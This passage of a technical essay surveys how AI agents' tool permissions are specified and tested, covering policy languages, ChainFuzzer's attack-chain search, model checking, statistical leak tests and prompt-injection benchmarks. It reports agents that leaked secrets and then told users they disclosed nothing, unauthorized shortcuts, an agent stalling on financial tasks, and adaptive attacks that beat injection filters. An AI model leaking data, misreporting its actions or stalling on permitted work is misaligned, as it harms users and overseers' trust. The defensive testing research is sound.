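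Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS's newer language Dogwood can require an approval before a sale or cap a running total, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on rules that depend on history. Such rules are also easy to get wrong. For example, a rule might cap an agent's transfers at $5,000, and the agent might send three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule counts only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has finished. Counting requested transfers instead would block the third. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the history covers only one session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session resets the count.

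### When a proved policy is the wrong one

A solver can show that a policy is consistent, or that it meets a stated property, but somebody still has to state the right property. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that never lets its finance managers pay an invoice outside business hours. The invoice must also have approval, but managers working on the company's network can skip that second condition. The requirement is

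hours ∧ (approved ∨ network),

but it is natural to write the exception as a separate rule, which gives

(hours ∧ approved) ∨ network.

The second policy is valid and contains no contradiction, but it lets a manager on the company's network issue payments at midnight. A solver would find this mistake, but only if somebody had stated, as a property to check, that no payment may happen outside business hours.

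The data available to the policy can also lack facts that the intended rule depends on. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) describe a musician who lets her band download her new album. If the system records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. Later checks can't reveal the error, because they use the same records, which don't show who belongs to which band.

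### Who should write it?

No one person has all the information that Alice's promise requires. Alice can state the purpose, the folder's owner can decide who may read the files, and perhaps only the channel's developers know about the digest. Sharma and Grossman expect application developers to write the mappings from calls to resources, and consider this work AC4A's biggest practical limitation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) assigns the rules to security, compliance and operations teams, who can set them without changing the agent's code. Those teams are well placed to set company-wide limits, but less well placed to specify what one team wants from its assistant this month.

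Models can draft policies, but they often get the meaning wrong. Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 written requirements and checked each resulting policy against a set of floors, ceilings and similar properties:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained for the task | 99.7% | 48.0% |

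Each model had one attempt and no feedback from the solver. The two trained models failed more than half the time, even though the test requirements came from the same 44 templates as their training material.

Vatsa and colleagues get better results by settling the specification first. Their system, AutoCedar, splits the requirements into small statements, which a person or a second model approves one at a time. It calculates floors and ceilings from the approved statements, and a model then revises the policy until the solver finds no violation. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar matched it exactly in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies all passed their own floors and ceilings, so the errors were in the specifications. In 17 of them, the floor required access that the correct policy denies.

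Those 200 requirements were more explicit than real ones usually are. On 316 requests taken from three real requirements documents, AutoCedar decided 268 correctly, while direct writing decided 109 correctly. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its description of the data could not express.

There is less evidence about how well people write policies. Fourteen participants compared policies from the two methods and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But neither study had people write policies for the same requirements, so neither shows whether people would do better than the models. Naive manifests did poorly in the ChainCaps study, which suggests that care and expertise matter a great deal.

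AutoCedar's reviewer also answers questions about whether a list of permitted cases is complete. For Alice, one such question could be whether anyone outside the channel may ever receive the assistant's posts, which might have prompted someone to mention the digest. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested how reliably people answer such questions.

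## How can combined permissions be tested?

An agent with 20 tools can call them in 380 different sequences of two or 6,840 sequences of three (20 × 19 × 18), without repeating a tool. The result can also depend on the data, the wording of the request and who is present, and the agent may behave differently on each run. Testing each sequence 100 times would take 684,000 runs for the sequences of three alone. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and they need a way to tell whether each result was right.

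### Covering many combinations with few tests

One test can cover several combinations at once. Suppose a chat service has three settings: an assistant that answers from files open to all staff, guest accounts for outsiders, and a history that newcomers can read. There are eight ways to set them, but four tests are enough to include every setting of every pair:

| Test | Assistant uses staff files | Guests can join | Newcomers see old posts |
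|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Testers call such a table a covering array, and the method combinatorial testing. Twenty on/off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair. The number of tests needed to cover every group of t settings grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings and v is the number of values each can take. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger groups requires many more.

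The four tests above would miss a familiar failure, in which a guest joins a channel and reads an earlier answer based on a staff file. The failure occurs only when all three settings are on, and none of the tests turns on all three.

How many conditions to test together depends on how many it takes to cause real failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has seen none that needed more than six, and says that testing all groups of four to six is, within reason, "effectively exhaustive". Testing only pairs is weaker. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that it can reveal between 50 and 97 per cent of faults, depending on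 the study. On an archived page, NIST's Rick Kuhn calls the evidence from six early studies, one of which used planted errors, "certainly not conclusive".

The method suits permission settings well, because each setting has a short list of values and a tester can choose them freely. It suits an agent's actions less well, because the order of tool calls matters and a tester can't simply make an agent call three tools in a chosen order. An ordinary covering array also ignores order, although NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance ACTS* lists later work on sequences of events. Text has no short list of values either, so somebody has to decide which differences between two emails count. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), on testing models that answer questions about images, points out that this choice of factors determines what the coverage guarantees. NIST's limit of six comes from ordinary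 software, so it is not evidence about how many tool calls a leak may require.

### Working backwards from a dangerous operation

Most of the 6,840 sequences can't do much harm, so a tester can start from the tools that could. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe a program that does this for agents whose source code is available:

1. It scans each tool's code for dangerous operations, such as running a command or querying a database. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can affect what the operation does.
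2. It works backwards from each sink to tools that could supply its input, either directly or through something stored, such as a file. A language model then discards chains that make no sense as a task.
3. It writes a request meant to lead the agent along the chain, compares what the agent did with what it should have done, and repairs the request. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.
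4. It puts a harmful test input into the user's message or into outside content, and checks whether the input affects the sink. If the model refuses, it varies the input's form and tries again.

The third step matters because agents often don't follow the first version of the request. In a sample of 200 chains, they followed it in 27 per cent of runs and followed the repaired version in 95 per cent. The fourth step gives developers a recorded run that they can repeat, rather than only a warning that a chain looks risky. The standard of proof varies by kind of sink. For most kinds, the program checks for a visible effect or a request to a forbidden address, but for tools that run commands, it requires only that the test input reached the operation.

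Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. It found 2,388 candidate chains and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 need at least two tools, so tests of single tools would have missed 83 per cent of the confirmed total. The other 63 need only one tool, although Jiang and colleagues cite all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities.

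ChainFuzzer examined few of the possible tool sequences. An application with 50 tools, about the average in the study, has 117,600 ordered sequences of three different tools. ChainFuzzer examined about 119 chains per application and took 3.4 hours on each application. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183. They didn't measure how many dangerous chains ChainFuzzer missed.

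These results show that the flaws are common in such applications, but not how often they would cause harm. ChainFuzzer generated its requests to steer the agent into each chain, and ordinary users might seldom ask for anything similar. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful input came from the user. That is serious for a company that runs an agent for strangers, but less so for Alice, who would be attacking her own assistant. ChainFuzzer also looks for five kinds of dangerous operation, all familiar from ordinary software security, and emailing a salary summary to the wrong colleague is not one of them.

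### Searching for the shortest failure

A different approach is to search a simplified model of the agent instead of running the agent. AL-SYNTH, the program that Pandey and colleagues built to find violations of their five-part policy, uses bounded model checking. Somebody first writes down the possible states, the actions, the local check on each action and the rule for the whole run. A solver then looks for a run of n actions that satisfies

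start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, a₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) ∧ broken(sₙ).

Here step(s, a, s′) means that action a passes its local check in state s and leads to state s′, and broken(sₙ) means that the final state violates the rule. The search starts with short runs and increases n until it finds a violation. The shortest failure is usually the easiest for a developer to understand. Suppose Alice agreed to share three days of her calendar and the local check allows any single day. The solver finds no violation for n = 1, 2 or 3, and at n = 4 it returns four permitted disclosures that together break the rule.

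Violations of some rules, such as the rule that a meeting offer must not depend on why Alice is busy, can only be found by comparing two runs. For these rules, AL-SYNTH uses two copies of the model, requires both to have the same request and the same permitted information, and searches for a pair of runs that disclose different things. In the scheduling model, each run in the shortest such pair has three actions: collect the calendar, work out the free slots and report one.

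Pandey and colleagues checked the solver against a program that tries every possible run of some small models. The solver reported only real failures and found every failure up to the chosen length, and its shortest failures were as short as possible. The two programs also gave the same answer in all 72 cases on whether each of nine levels of guard could detect each of the eight classes of violation.

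On a model with 11 actions, finding one shortest failure took between 0.02 and 0.07 seconds for lengths up to 12, while listing all 29,337 failures at length 7 took 118 seconds. A developer usually needs only one failure. However, these times come from a single small model and don't show how the method would perform on a real office's tools.

ChainFuzzer runs real software but can miss chains. AL-SYNTH finds every failure up to its length limit, but only in the model it is given. If that model leaves out the daily digest that emails a channel's posts to the whole department, the solver can't find the leak the digest causes. It also can't find a failure that takes more actions than the limit allows.

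### Tests that need no known answer

It is often unclear what an agent should have answered, but easier to say how its answer should change when something else does. Metamorphic testing, which three researchers proposed in 1998, uses such relations. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring: a program should return the same result for a number and its negative, and a tester can check this without working out either square. Three relations of this kind are useful for permissions:

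| Change | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Remove Carol from a group | Nobody can obtain anything that they couldn't obtain before |
| Split one agent's task between two | Whoever sent the request learns nothing extra, apart from what the company chose to release |
| Change a secret | Anything that may not depend on the secret stays the same, or equally likely |

A test of the first relation should compare everything each person can obtain by any route. In the shared channel described earlier, Alice and Bob could open the supplier contract but Carol couldn't, so the assistant refused to discuss it. Once Carol leaves, the assistant may discuss it with Bob. A test that compared only the assistant's answers would report that access had widened, even though Bob could already open the contract himself.

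The second relation would reveal the leak in the refund hand-off. A tester sends the request to the support agent alone and records the reply, then repeats the request with the support agent allowed to consult the operations agent. The new reply may contain the decision, which the company meant to release. If it also contains the customer's address, the test fails.

A relation can hold even when the system is wrong. If Carol should never have been in the group, a test that removes her may pass without revealing the mistake. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured how often this happens on language tasks. In about 27 per cent of cases the relation held although the original answer was wrong, and in about 11 per cent it failed although the original answer was right. Those failures could still have revealed real errors, because the answer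 to the changed question might have been wrong.

### How many runs does a paired test need?

The third relation needs a paired test, in which two sets of runs differ only in the secret. A tester could use the two versions of Alice's week described earlier, one with an ordinary meeting and one with a confidential interview. The tester runs the scheduling assistant many times on each version, in mixed order and in a fresh session each time, and counts how often it offers slot 11 in each version.

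Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 with probability p in ordinary weeks and q in interview weeks. The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

This allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 10 per cent chance of missing the difference. If p is 10 per cent, the formula gives:

| Offers of slot 11 in interview weeks | Runs of each version |
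|---|---|
| 50% | 23 |
| 30% | 79 |
| 20% | 263 |
| 15% | 915 |

Suppose the tester makes 263 runs of each version, and the assistant offers slot 11 in 26 of the ordinary weeks and 53 of the interview weeks. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 16. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence of a leak. If the counts were 26 and 29, the interval would run from −4 to +6. That wouldn't prove that the offers are independent of the interview, but it would make a difference of 10 points unlikely.

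A test of an agent therefore needs a third verdict besides pass and fail, which *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calls "inconclusive". If the company had decided in advance to tolerate a difference of up to 10 points, the second result would be a pass. If the limit were 5 points, it would be inconclusive, and the tester would need more runs.

Bhardwaj uses similar formulas to detect when a change has made an agent worse, and says that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs. That looks too low, because the paper's own formula for comparing two versions gives 215 runs of each for a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. A tester can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, under a rule fixed beforehand. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this reduced the number by 78 per cent.

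### A paired test of real models

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) is a large test of this sort on agents that use a web browser. The user asks the agent to read a page containing a private fact, such as membership of a trade union, and tells it not to reveal personal details to other sites. The agent then does a second task on another site, such as signing up for an event. That site offers an option for each of several organizations and a general option that works equally well.

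An agent might choose the union's option for reasons unrelated to the secret, so the researchers added three controls. They ran the second task alone, without the page that contains the secret. They also varied the secret between runs and shuffled the options. Across six models, agents that had read a secret chose the matching option in 61.1 per cent of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given option in only 1.2 per cent of sessions when the secret matched a different one. In about a third of the sessions where the agent leaked the secret, it told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

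The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, found no leak in 80 scheduling episodes. An important difference is that the second website offered options that named the possible secrets, and choosing the matching one could look like good service. After subtracting the rate without the secret, the leak rate was under 3 per cent of sessions for the user's bank, but it averaged 83 per cent for the ten most exposed kinds of secret, which included occupation and subscription level. The websites were simple and artificial, so the rates may differ on real ones. But the result shows that current models can let a secret affect a visible choice even when nobody attacks them and the user has asked them not to.

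Asking an agent directly for the secret would be a poor substitute for such a test. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but statistical analysis detected leakage.

### What do agent benchmarks test?

Most developers rely on published benchmarks, and what a good score means depends on the benchmark. After each planted attack, AgentDojo checks the final state, for instance whether the agent sent a forbidden email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), this is more reliable than asking a model to judge. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces their fixed attacks with ones that a model keeps rewriting. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has no attacker. Each of its 648 samples offers a slow, permitted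 way to finish the task and a tempting, unauthorized shortcut.

| Benchmark | Does it look for harmful combinations of permitted calls? | Do the attacks adapt? | Does it measure useful work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Not specifically | No | Yes |
| AgentDyn | Not specifically | No | Yes, including changes of plan |
| AutoDojo | Not specifically | Yes | Yes |
| Authorization Drift | Not specifically | No attacker | Every task has a permitted solution |
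| The ChainCaps tasks | Yes | Only in a separate test | Yes, with 26 harmless tasks |

The first column is the weakest. Attacks in AgentDojo usually involve two tools, since text from one leads to a call to another, but their goal is an action the user didn't ask for. A guard that recognizes planted instructions could get a perfect score and still let Bob's salary into the notice file. *ChainWatch* (2026) found that two MCP benchmarks contain no sequences of calls. *AgentLAB* (2026) comes closer, with chains of individually harmless calls and an attacking model that revises its requests when it gets stuck.

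Attacks that adapt to a defence can succeed much more often than fixed ones. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent succeeded once AutoDojo adapted them. AutoDojo had no access to the filter, only to whether each attempt worked. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but only Progent did the same against adapted attacks. Agents were also much easier to mislead when the user told them to do whatever a document said than when the user named the action.

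Usefulness matters because an agent that does nothing will pass any test for forbidden actions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off financial tasks instead of completing them. The researchers changed the prompt so that the agent would act. Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences they tested either made the agent much less useful or were insecure.

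### What a passed test leaves open

A test result applies only to the route tested. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical planted text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text in 8.8 per cent of cases when it was in the output and 74.6 per cent when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. Among 13 models, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed places in the safety ranking depending on where the text was put. The median underestimate from testing only outputs was small, at 1.4 percentage points, but a developer can't tell in advance which models are the exceptions.

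Even a long series of successful tests can't rule out rare failures. If an agent passes 100 independent runs without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an assistant that handles 1,000 such requests a day would leak about 30 times a day. A low average rate also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the requests that cause leaks.

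### When to test again

Adding a tool to an agent that has 20 creates 40 new ordered pairs and 1,140 new ordered triples. Testing those takes much less work than repeating all the earlier tests. But the new tool's description enters the model's context, where it can change how the agent uses the other tools even if the agent never calls the new one, so a tester should also repeat a sample of the old sequences.

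Changing an existing tool raises the same concern. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes attacks that make small edits to several of an agent's add-on skills, so that the skills cause harm only when they run together. Reviewers who checked each edit separately would approve them all, so testers have to run the edited skills as a set.

A new model or a new system prompt can change the agent's behaviour in every sequence, so all the behaviour tests need repeating. Companies also need to run some tests on a schedule, because model providers sometimes update a model without notice. Bhardwaj suggests replaying recorded runs to save money. This works for checking a new rule against old behaviour, but it can't show what a new model would do.

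Proofs about fixed rules last longer. The ChainCaps theorem still holds after a model upgrade, but its assumptions need rechecking when someone adds a tool, edits a manifest or opens a new route around the proxy. Proofs about a Cedar policy also hold after a model upgrade, and a solver can recheck the policy whenever someone edits it. A feature outside the agent can also invalidate an earlier result. If the company turns on the daily digest, the assistant's code, model and permissions stay the same, but its posts have new readers, so every test that counted only the channel's members is out of date.
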